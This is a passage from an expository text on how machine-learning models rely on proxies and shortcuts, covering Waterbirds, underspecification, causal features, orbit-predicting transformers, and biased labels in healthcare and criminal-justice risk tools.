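Collecting more cases from the original source would not change this, because the classifier that follows $P$ is already the best one for that source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, meaning that the most accurate predictor for the training data has to use the misleading feature. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink improved its predictions, possibly because the doctors knew things that the photographs did not show.

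### When the proxy is only easier to learn

Training can also favour a proxy that is a worse guide than the reason. Grass is a worse guide to whether a photograph shows a cow than the cow itself, yet image classifiers that do well on cows in pasture can fail on a cow at the beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such failures under the name "shortcut learning". Its simplest demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller. A network could therefore sort the pictures perfectly by shape, location or number of white pixels. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

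This result depended on the network's design as well as the data. The network was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the image, could not have taken this shortcut. When several rules fit the data equally well, then, the learning method determines which one the network learns.

It can even favour a rule that fits worse. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small network and an artificial task. A case is a string of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two entries differ and $-1$ if they are the same. Neither entry predicts the label on its own, so the network has to learn the combination. The third entry is a proxy that matches the label except in a small share $\lambda$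 of cases. Unlike $R$, the reason here (whether the first two entries differ) predicts the label perfectly, so an ideal classifier would ignore the proxy.

The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a batch of cases and nudges the weights to reduce the loss on them. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the network learns the proxy first, and exponentially fast. After that, the cases in which the proxy is right have little loss left, so they barely change the weights. Only the conflict cases still push the weights strongly towards the correct rule, and they are rare. The theorem applies when $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the strings get longer. Accuracy then approaches 100 per cent on ordinary cases and zero on conflict cases, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if there were no proxy.

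That is an extreme condition, since the conflict cases all but vanish. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when the share of conflict cases stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule as well, though it never forgets the proxy. The tendency to learn the proxy first looks fairly general. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for a different simplified model and finds that the proxy's contribution to a network's output settles much sooner than that of the relevant feature. A developer who stops training once average accuracy levels off may therefore stop too early.

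Training favours a proxy more strongly when the proxy and the reason rarely conflict. In a standard test called Waterbirds, a network must tell land birds from water birds in pictures that combine a photographed bird with a land or water background. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a version in which bird and background mismatch in only 240 of 4,795 training images. A rule based only on the background is therefore right for 95 per cent of the training images, and learning about birds can raise that accuracy by at most five points.

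Theorists disagree about whether ordinary training corrects a reliance on shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* treats parts of a network as competing strategies and concludes that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, while SGD on small batches favours the relevant features because of its randomness. This result and LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem could both be true, even though they also use SGD. Their theorem requires very large batches, which leave little randomness, and a limited amount of training, whereas the game-theoretic result concerns where training ends up in the long run.

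More data helps up to a point, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of where that point lies. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of $N$ cases, one first describes a rule and then corrects the rule's mistakes, so the total cost in bits is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits per case that its imperfect predictions waste. Suppose that a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per case, while a bird rule takes 2,100 bits and wastes 0.1. Below 5,000 cases the background rule is cheaper, and above that the bird rule is. Now add an elaborate rule that also works out from small details where each photograph was taken and exploits the habits of each place. It takes 12,100 bits and wastes nothing.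 Beyond 100,000 cases it becomes the cheapest, and it may fail in a place it has never met.

On this account, a learner uses simple shortcuts when it has little data, the robust rule when it has more, and complicated shortcuts when it has more still. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits to which they had added misleading colours and watermarks, and the networks switched between features largely as predicted. Watermarked digits are very different from medical records, but the theory fits a warning from Geirhos and colleagues that shortcuts do not disappear just because a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

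### Models that score equally and then diverge

D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures involve no conflict between accuracy and good behaviour. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same held-out score. The score then gives the process no way to favour a model that behaves well in use.

The clearest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. In the usual textbook model, infected people pass on a disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. At the start, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts can be used to estimate only this rate. It is 0.2 a day if $\beta$ is 0.3 and people are infectious for ten days, and also if $\beta$ is 0.7 and they are infectious for two. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the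 share of the population infected at the peak is 30 per cent in the first and less than 5 per cent in the second. In the simulations, the version the algorithm returned depended on its starting value of $D$.

The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores to predict pressure inside the eye, using records from the UK Biobank. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that any one of a cluster can stand in for the others, and each score used a different selection. The scores did about equally well on British participants but varied widely on participants the study classed as "non-British". Performance on the two groups was only weakly correlated (the rank correlation was 0.135). The researchers also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. All scored close to 75.9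 per cent on the standard test, but that score did not determine how well they withstood changes to the images.

Retraining the model several times helps to tell the two kinds of failure apart. In the example with $R$ and $P$, every well-trained classifier follows $P$, so all of them fail in the same way after the shift, whereas underspecified models fail in different ways. The remedies also differ. When several models score equally, a developer can choose the well-behaved one without losing accuracy, but switching from $P$ to $R$ lowers accuracy on the original population by five points.

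### Whether causal features transfer better

One remedy for fragile proxies is to train only on features that cause the outcome, on the theory that causal mechanisms stay the same from place to place while correlations change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models in some domains of each dataset and tested them in others.

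The researchers sorted the features using existing research. For diabetes, they counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causes. They classed obesity, diet and exercise as only "arguably causal", because people also change how they live once they have the disease. They classed high blood pressure and high cholesterol as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes helps cause them.

In all 16 tasks, allowing for statistical error, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes, in both the original domains and new ones. The causal models lost no less accuracy in new domains, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more. Adding anti-causal features to the causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such features. Learning methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary methods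 given the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and hardly any gave better accuracy than the full set. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, where it helped to leave out the skill being tested, even though that skill is surely one of the causes.

These results are strong evidence against routinely dropping proxies, though Nastl and Hardt say they do not refute the theory behind the remedy. The theory guarantees the best performance in the worst case, when features may change by any amount, and in their simulations causal features did better only after a strong shift. The arithmetic of $R$ and $P$ also implies that a proxy is worth dropping only once it predicts worse than the reason. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more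 common outcome every time. When the measured causes are that weak, a proxy can get much worse and still be useful.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a further explanation. If each domain is only a reweighting of the others, with the same kinds of case in different proportions, then the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is right if people with the same features are equally likely to have the outcome in every domain. It doesn't hold for the shift in the $R$ and $P$ example, where every combination of $R$, $P$ and outcome occurs both before and after in different proportions, but the best classifier changes from one that follows $P$ to one that follows $R$.

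Causal features are also not the same as reasons. A cause of an illness may be no reason to treat anyone, while an effect, such as falling blood pressure from an infection, may be an excellent reason to give a patient intensive care. So the study shows that restricting a model to causes is usually a bad way to make it work in new settings. It doesn't show how well a model would work there if it relied on good measurements of the reasons.

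In later work, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study when causal knowledge does help. They consider linear regression with many labelled cases from the old population and a few from the new one. In their example, a model of skin cancer can use two causes and two symptoms. One symptom changes with skin tone, and nobody knows whether the other changes between the populations. The developer could use only the causes, which is safe but may predict poorly, or could also use the second symptom.

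A few labelled cases from the new population can show which candidate model is better there, provided that the models differ enough in error. The number of cases required is proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in error, so halving the gap doubles the number. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate with fewer cases. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, which is why causal knowledge helps most when the populations differ sharply. Kostin and colleagues also explain why methods that look for stable features so often perform worse than ordinary training. The stable features can seldom be identified from the data, and they may not predict much in the new population.

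### Retraining a network to use what it has learned

Removing the background from a photograph is harder than removing a column from a table, but it may not be necessary. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks that rely on the background have failed to learn about birds. They trained a network on images in which bird and background matched 95 per cent of the time. It scored 73.8 per cent on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. A network that had never seen a mismatched image still scored 94 per cent on grey, though only 38.4 per cent on the worst combination in the ordinary test.

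So those networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only the weights in this last layer, using a small set of images in which birds and backgrounds were balanced. This matched or beat far more complex methods.

The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and could have learned about birds there, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without that training. They used images with an easy handwritten digit in the upper half and a harder picture in the lower half that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks got every mismatched image wrong. If the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a simple classifier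 could still identify it from the networks' internal features. This failed only when the match was perfect and the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) replied directly to the paper's title with *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They tried the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations. LaBonte and Muthukumar raise a deeper worry, that such remedies assume networks learn the relevant feature alongside the proxy, which theory has yet to justify. Their own results are mixed. Where conflict cases all but vanish, the network has suppressed the relevant feature, so new final weights would have little of it to use. Where conflict cases keep a constant share,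 the network seems to divide into one part for the proxy and another for the correct rule, as retraining requires.

Whoever retrains the model also has to know which proxy to balance. In the $R$ and $P$ example, they would collect cases in which $P$ is right half the time. The refitted model would give $P$ no weight and score 90 per cent everywhere, even where relying on $P$ would still have given 95.

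### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict almost perfectly in every ordinary test and still lack the structure that explains the answers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' next positions in solar systems it had never seen with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

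Kepler could predict orbits too, by fitting ellipses. Newton explained them by a force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them, and this law also applies to problems beyond orbits. To test whether the transformer had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor. They then used software to search for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same software recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

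A test with the board game Othello suggests that such models can learn which moves are legal without learning where every piece is. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until they proposed mostly legal ones, then had them reconstruct the board. The networks often put pieces in the wrong places, but the same next moves were legal on the reconstructed board as on the real one. Training had rewarded them for predicting the next move, which didn't require knowing the exact board.

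Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from the set-up, not from transformers as such. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, which improved predictions. Even so, a network that could use the last 100 positions modelled the orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler had. The ellipse's dimensions could be decoded almost perfectly from the network's internal activity ($R^2$ of about 0.998), and the forces less accurately (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the network to the last two positions, which are all that Newton's mechanics requires, the forces could be decoded with an $R^2$ of 0.999.

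This shows that a transformer can represent the forces, but not that it uses them, since a quantity can be decoded from a network without affecting its output. In *From Kepler to Newton*, the ellipse-fitting network made the more accurate long forecasts, because noise in individual positions disturbed it less. A developer who chose by predictive score would therefore have picked the model without Newton's forces. That choice would do no harm for a single planet and its sun, since the orbit really is an ellipse, but the model's forecasts would go wrong if a passing star disturbed the orbit.

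### Whether confidence gives the error away

The classifier that follows $P$ does not become less confident whenever its proxy fails, which makes its use of a proxy harder for users to tolerate. After the shift, it still reports 99.4 per cent confidence when $R$ and $P$ agree, although it is right in only 90 per cent of those cases. When they disagree, it reports 68 per cent confidence and is right in 10 per cent of cases.

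In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) investigated the same problem in language models. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth date, a birth city and a university, and trained small models on texts about half of them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers then tried to detect when a model was making things up, using measures of its uncertainty and classifiers applied to its internal activity. Some of these methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most did badly at a $\rho$ of 0.9.

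Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did not solve the problem. As the correlation grew stronger, they gave that answer less often and also recalled less about people in their training data. Larger models did no better, though the largest had only about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in full-sized models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5. For a set of short factual questions, they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When these things appeared together more often, the models were more confident and repeated their answers more consistently. In two open models, the methods for detecting errors fell to barely better than chance where the association was strongest. This evidence is weaker than that from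 the experiment with invented people, because a great deal may also be known about things that often appear together, and confidence is then appropriate.

A theorem in the same paper helps to explain the result. Wang and colleagues prove that when one answer is right for 99 per cent of inputs of some kind, a broad class of models that generalise well will also be confident about new inputs of that kind. This confidence is not irrational, since the answer is usually right, but like the Blue Bus Company's market share, it reflects only a pattern in the group. A model trained on no text about a particular Ms Volkov may assign a 90 per cent probability to her having been born in Russia, and it would assign the same probability if she had been born in Chicago.

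## When the recorded outcome stands in for the real goal

A network that classifies birds by the backgrounds of their photographs still has correct labels, because someone looked at each photograph and recorded which kind of bird it showed. In medicine and criminal justice, the labels often record something other than what the decision is about, such as what a hospital spent, who died under the treatment of the time, or whom the police arrested. A model trained on such labels can predict them accurately from relevant features and still recommend the wrong action.

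### Spending as a measure of need

American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms, from a class that by industry estimates covered about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict her medical spending in the next. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

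The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score. Yet the algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted its label well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

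The fault lay in using spending as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors may still have kept Black patients from getting care. An accurate forecast of spending therefore had to understate how ill they were. The algorithm failed to account for a normative reason, illness that had not led to treatment. Comparing the scores with a separate measure of illness revealed this, which testing on held-out patients could not have done because their label was also spending.

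Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
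| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients. A developer might overlook this because each model does best on its own label and fairly well on the others.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with spending reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. In 2019, an improved label was planned but not yet in general use.

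Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to the case in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using synthetic records that the 2019 team had generated from the originals. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, close to the actual average of 1.36. But when they divided patients into five groups by the features that predict illness, the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for the sickest group, which held a third of the records, and too many for the other four.

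The racial gap in this audit has two sources. Black patients were more likely to be in the sickest group, where the score was too low for everyone (49 per cent of their records, against 33 per cent for white patients). Within that group, the score also underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for white patients. Raising all the scores in the group would fix the first problem but not the second. A new model trained on illness had no detectable racial gap within any group, though a small one remained overall. A matching model trained on spending also overestimated the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men, which an audit by race alone would not have shown. These figures come from synthetic data, so they may not hold exactly for the original patients. The audit was possible only because the data included illness as well as spending.

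### Patients who survived because of their treatment

An accurate label can also mislead. In the mid-1990s, an American project tested models that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model, a set of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

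A hospital that followed this rule would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because doctors admitted them. The model left out the reason for admitting them, which was the danger they would have faced without treatment. Testing on held-out patients did not reveal the error, because doctors had treated those patients the same way and asthma predicted survival for them too. Correcting the model would probably have slightly lowered its accuracy on those patients.

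The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew how to remove, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analyzed a dataset of 14,199 patients from the project, using a model whose parts a doctor can inspect. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forest (0.846). It reproduced the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients had also received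 earlier and more aggressive care. According to a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s researchers had missed the chest-pain pattern because the rule-based system had learned no rule about it.

Inspecting the model can reveal a suspicious curve, but not what the curve should be. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. How far to raise it is a medical judgement, because most of the asthmatic patients in the records had received intensive care, leaving little data on their risk without it. Collecting that data would require doctors to withhold the care from people they believed to be in danger, which Caruana considers unethical. If someone only deletes the term and retrains the model, related features such as wheezing may pick up part of the same pattern.

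### Predicting an outcome and predicting what an action would change

The pneumonia project wanted to know whom to admit, which depends on how much admission would help. Let $Y=1$ mean that a patient dies, and let $A$ be 1 if the hospital admits her and 0 if it sends her home. A model trained on past records estimates

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=\sum_{a} P(A=a\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid x,A=a),$$

which is the risk for patients with features $x$ given how doctors used to treat them. The benefit of admission is a different quantity,

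$$\Delta(x)=P(Y_0=1\mid x)-P(Y_1=1\mid x),$$

where $Y_0$ is what would happen if the hospital sent the patient home and $Y_1$ is what would happen if it admitted her.

Suppose 25 per cent of asthmatic patients would die if sent home and 5 per cent if admitted to hospital. Doctors have always admitted them, so their recorded death rate is 5 per cent. In a second group, 12 per cent would die if sent home and 10 per cent if admitted. Doctors have admitted half of this group at random, so its recorded death rate is 11 per cent. A model that predicts these records perfectly would rate the second group as higher risk, and a hospital that used it to set priorities would admit that group first. But admitting 100 asthmatic patients would save twenty lives, compared with two for 100 patients from the second group.

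Knowing each patient's risk without treatment would correct this mistake but wouldn't be enough. If 60 per cent of patients with terminal cancer would die at home and 59 per cent would die in hospital, they have the highest risk of any group but gain the least from admission. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the care-management programmes rely on a similar assumption, that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Changing the label from spending to illness leaves this assumption in place. The 84 per cent reduction therefore shows that the new scores reflected illness more equally, but it is still unknown how much more good the programme would do.

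A randomised trial can estimate $\Delta$ directly. Without one, researchers can compare similar patients who received different treatment, but only if they have measured everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They also need patients of each kind who went without the treatment, and few asthmatic patients did. More records of the same kind won't solve the problem. Many different causal models can produce the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge, as Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain in a 2020 essay that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

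Once a model is in use, it can also influence the outcomes that people later use to judge it. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (Cofone 2026) describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT reported that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the prediction. If staff met that target, the recorded stays would closely match the predictions and make the tool look good, whether or not patients were ready to go home.

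Evidence of a problem had to come from elsewhere. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one in 500 patients appealed, and about nine in ten of those who did won. Patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, so their success rate is weak evidence about the other denials. In March 2026, a federal court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, including policies and training materials. Cofone advises organisations to ask what such a system optimises, and whether that is what they care about, before they buy it.

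### Offences that do not lead to arrests

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but nobody has a complete record of crimes. Developers therefore train risk tools on arrests or convictions. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, for a person with features $x$,

$$P(\text{arrest}\mid x)=P(\text{offence}\mid x)\,q(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that someone with those features who offends is arrested for it. If $q$ is the same for everyone, a model trained on arrests understates every risk but still ranks people correctly. If $q$ varies with the features, the ranking can be wrong.

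Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that a feature that improves predictions of rearrest can worsen predictions of reoffending. Two men might have identical arrest records, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood and one from a lightly policed one. Fewer offences are needed to build up that record under heavy policing, so the first man may well be less likely to offend again. If his risk is 30 per cent and the other man's is 50, and the police would arrest the first man in 60 per cent of cases and the second in 20, their probabilities of rearrest are 18 and 10 per cent. A model that uses the neighbourhood predicts rearrest correctly but ranks the first man as the higher risk, although he is less likely to reoffend. A model without it rates the two men equally, which is less accurate about arrests but closer to the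 truth about offending. In a stylised simulation, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that the simpler model was always worse at predicting arrests but sometimes better at predicting behaviour.

A model trained on arrests doesn't isolate what a person is likely to do, because arrests also depend on where the police look. Held-out arrests depend on this too, so testing the model on them may not reveal the problem. Its size varies with the offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, where the police go looking for offenders. For violent crimes known to the police, however, several studies found that Black offenders were less likely to be arrested than white ones. A developer who adjusted every label on the assumption that arrests always exaggerate offending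 by Black people could therefore introduce a new error. Using only arrests for violence might give a better label, but *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that there are far fewer of them.

To detect the distortion, researchers need information about crime that doesn't come from the police. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) combines arrest records from Harris County, Texas, with national surveys on drug use and crime victimization. If surveys suggest that one offence in ten leads to arrest, someone with two arrests has probably committed about twenty offences, eighteen of them unrecorded. Among people with similar arrest histories, the paper finds relatively modest racial bias in risk tools. But this comparison can mislead, according to the paper, because people with the same number of arrests may have committed very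 different numbers of offences. Surveys can only partly correct for this, since they give average arrest rates for groups and can't identify who committed the unrecorded offences.

Another option is to predict something that police activity affects less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, rates studies that measure whether defendants fail to appear in court as more reliable. That outcome suits decisions about bail better than decisions about public safety. Courts and prisons still commonly use predictions of rearrest. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the best model predicts rearrest over one or two years with just under 70 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy for reoffending could be higher or lower.

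### Diagnoses that doctors did not record

Medical records are also selective. UK Biobank, a large British health study, tested the blood of everyone who enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor saw a need for it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the results for 186,449 participants with their medical records. The records showed no diagnosis or treatment for 19 per cent of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 32 per cent of those with poor kidney function and 62 per cent of those with haemoglobin in the anaemia range.

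The gaps followed a strong pattern. Jeong and colleagues used features such as age and recent contact with doctors to predict which people with diabetic-range results would already have a record. Of the tenth of people predicted to be least likely to have one, 20 per cent did, compared with 98 per cent of the tenth predicted to be most likely. These rates directly measure something very like $q(x)$. The variation was not always in the direction one might expect, since anaemia was more often on record for people who were poorer or not white.

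Jeong and colleagues then trained models to select which people without a diagnosis to test. When each model selected a tenth of them, those trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with abnormal results than those trained on the blood tests. Borderline cases that doctors had good reasons to leave alone may explain some of this difference, since a single abnormal result is not a diagnosis. They can't explain all of it, because for anaemia the difference grew to 48 per cent when only more severe results counted.

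Testing models against later diagnoses could lead researchers to choose the wrong one. Jeong and colleagues compared anaemia models trained on four different labels. The model trained on diagnoses over the following five years was the best at predicting later diagnoses but the worst at identifying people who had anaemia-range haemoglobin at enrolment. Later diagnoses were a much better test for diabetes, because doctors recorded 81 per cent of the initially unrecorded cases within five years, compared with 31 per cent for anaemia. Jeong and colleagues also cite a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did much worse when researchers evaluated it before treatment began, because part of its apparent predictive accuracy had come from signs that doctors already suspected the illness.

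### When a flawed label is good enough

A defender of these models can reply that every measure is imperfect. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) accepts that measurement bias is inevitable, but describes it as especially problematic when it skews the labels against a vulnerable group. Even the Biobank blood tests are imperfect. Training the diabetes model on them raised the share of non-white cases it found from 32 to 89 per cent, largely because it selected 74 per cent of undiagnosed non-white participants for testing. But the test measures HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar that may run higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so some of the additional cases may reflect this difference rather than higher blood sugar.

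The defender can add that a model with a flawed label may still improve on current practice, and there is some evidence for this. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the patients enrolled in the care-management programme had 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions. If the same number of places had gone to the patients whom a new model predicted would cost the most, the programme would have covered 4.7 per cent of conditions, but the share of its patients who were Black would have fallen from 19.2 to 17.2 per cent. Choosing patients by predicted illness would have covered 7.6 per cent of conditions and raised the share of Black patients to 29.2 per cent.

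These simulations don't settle the matter, because they ignore eligibility rules and other practical limits on enrolment, and because existing practice already relied on the commercial score. The Biobank results have a similar limitation. Finding one case of anaemia took 33 tests when patients were chosen at random, 15 with the model trained on diagnoses, and 11 with the model trained on blood tests. The diagnosis label was clearly useful despite its flaws, but doctors don't choose patients at random, and the study did not measure how many tests they would have needed.

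A fair comparison would use existing practice, the model with the flawed label, and a model with the best available label to select the same number of patients each. It would judge all three by an outcome close to the real goal, such as preventable deaths and emergencies, and report results separately for groups that the label may disadvantage. Randomly assigning patients or clinics to the three methods would show which does the most good. If that is impossible, researchers can measure the goal independently in a random sample that includes people whom none of the methods selected. This would show whom each method misses, but not how much they would have benefited from help.

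The strength of this defense depends on which alternative the model is compared with. If a model beats current practice, that is a good reason to prefer it to current practice, but not a reason to keep a flawed label when a better one is reasonably easy to get, as it was for the health-cost algorithm. When the label is arrest, even the comparison with current practice is difficult, because a risk tool that predicts rearrest better than judges do may get part of its advantage from predicting where the police will patrol.

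## Testing which features a model uses in medicine

Even with a good label, a model can reach the right answer from the wrong inputs. Some of the millions of pixels in a digital chest X-ray show the patient's lungs, while others reflect how a particular hospital takes X-rays. To find out which pixels a network relies on, researchers can test it at a new hospital, alter one feature, remove the image, or change the numbers inside the network, then see how the output changes. Each test can miss something that another would detect.

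### New hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays collected from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They knew of no earlier study that had tested such networks on X-rays from other hospitals. A network trained on Mount Sinai's images had an AUC of 0.802 on other patients there and 0.717 on patients at the NIH. A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on other NIH patients and 0.695 on patients at Mount Sinai. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to reveal a modest decline.

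A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had the highest AUC, but that score was also the most misleading. The network reached 0.931 on held-out patients from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.815 in Indiana. The combined score was higher because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In roughly three out of four pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from the NIH, so a model could rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

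A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two sources. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right indicated the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image.

To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital as a proxy, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5 per cent of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, which made the hospital a more informative proxy, the network's score rose to 0.899 on held-out patients but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

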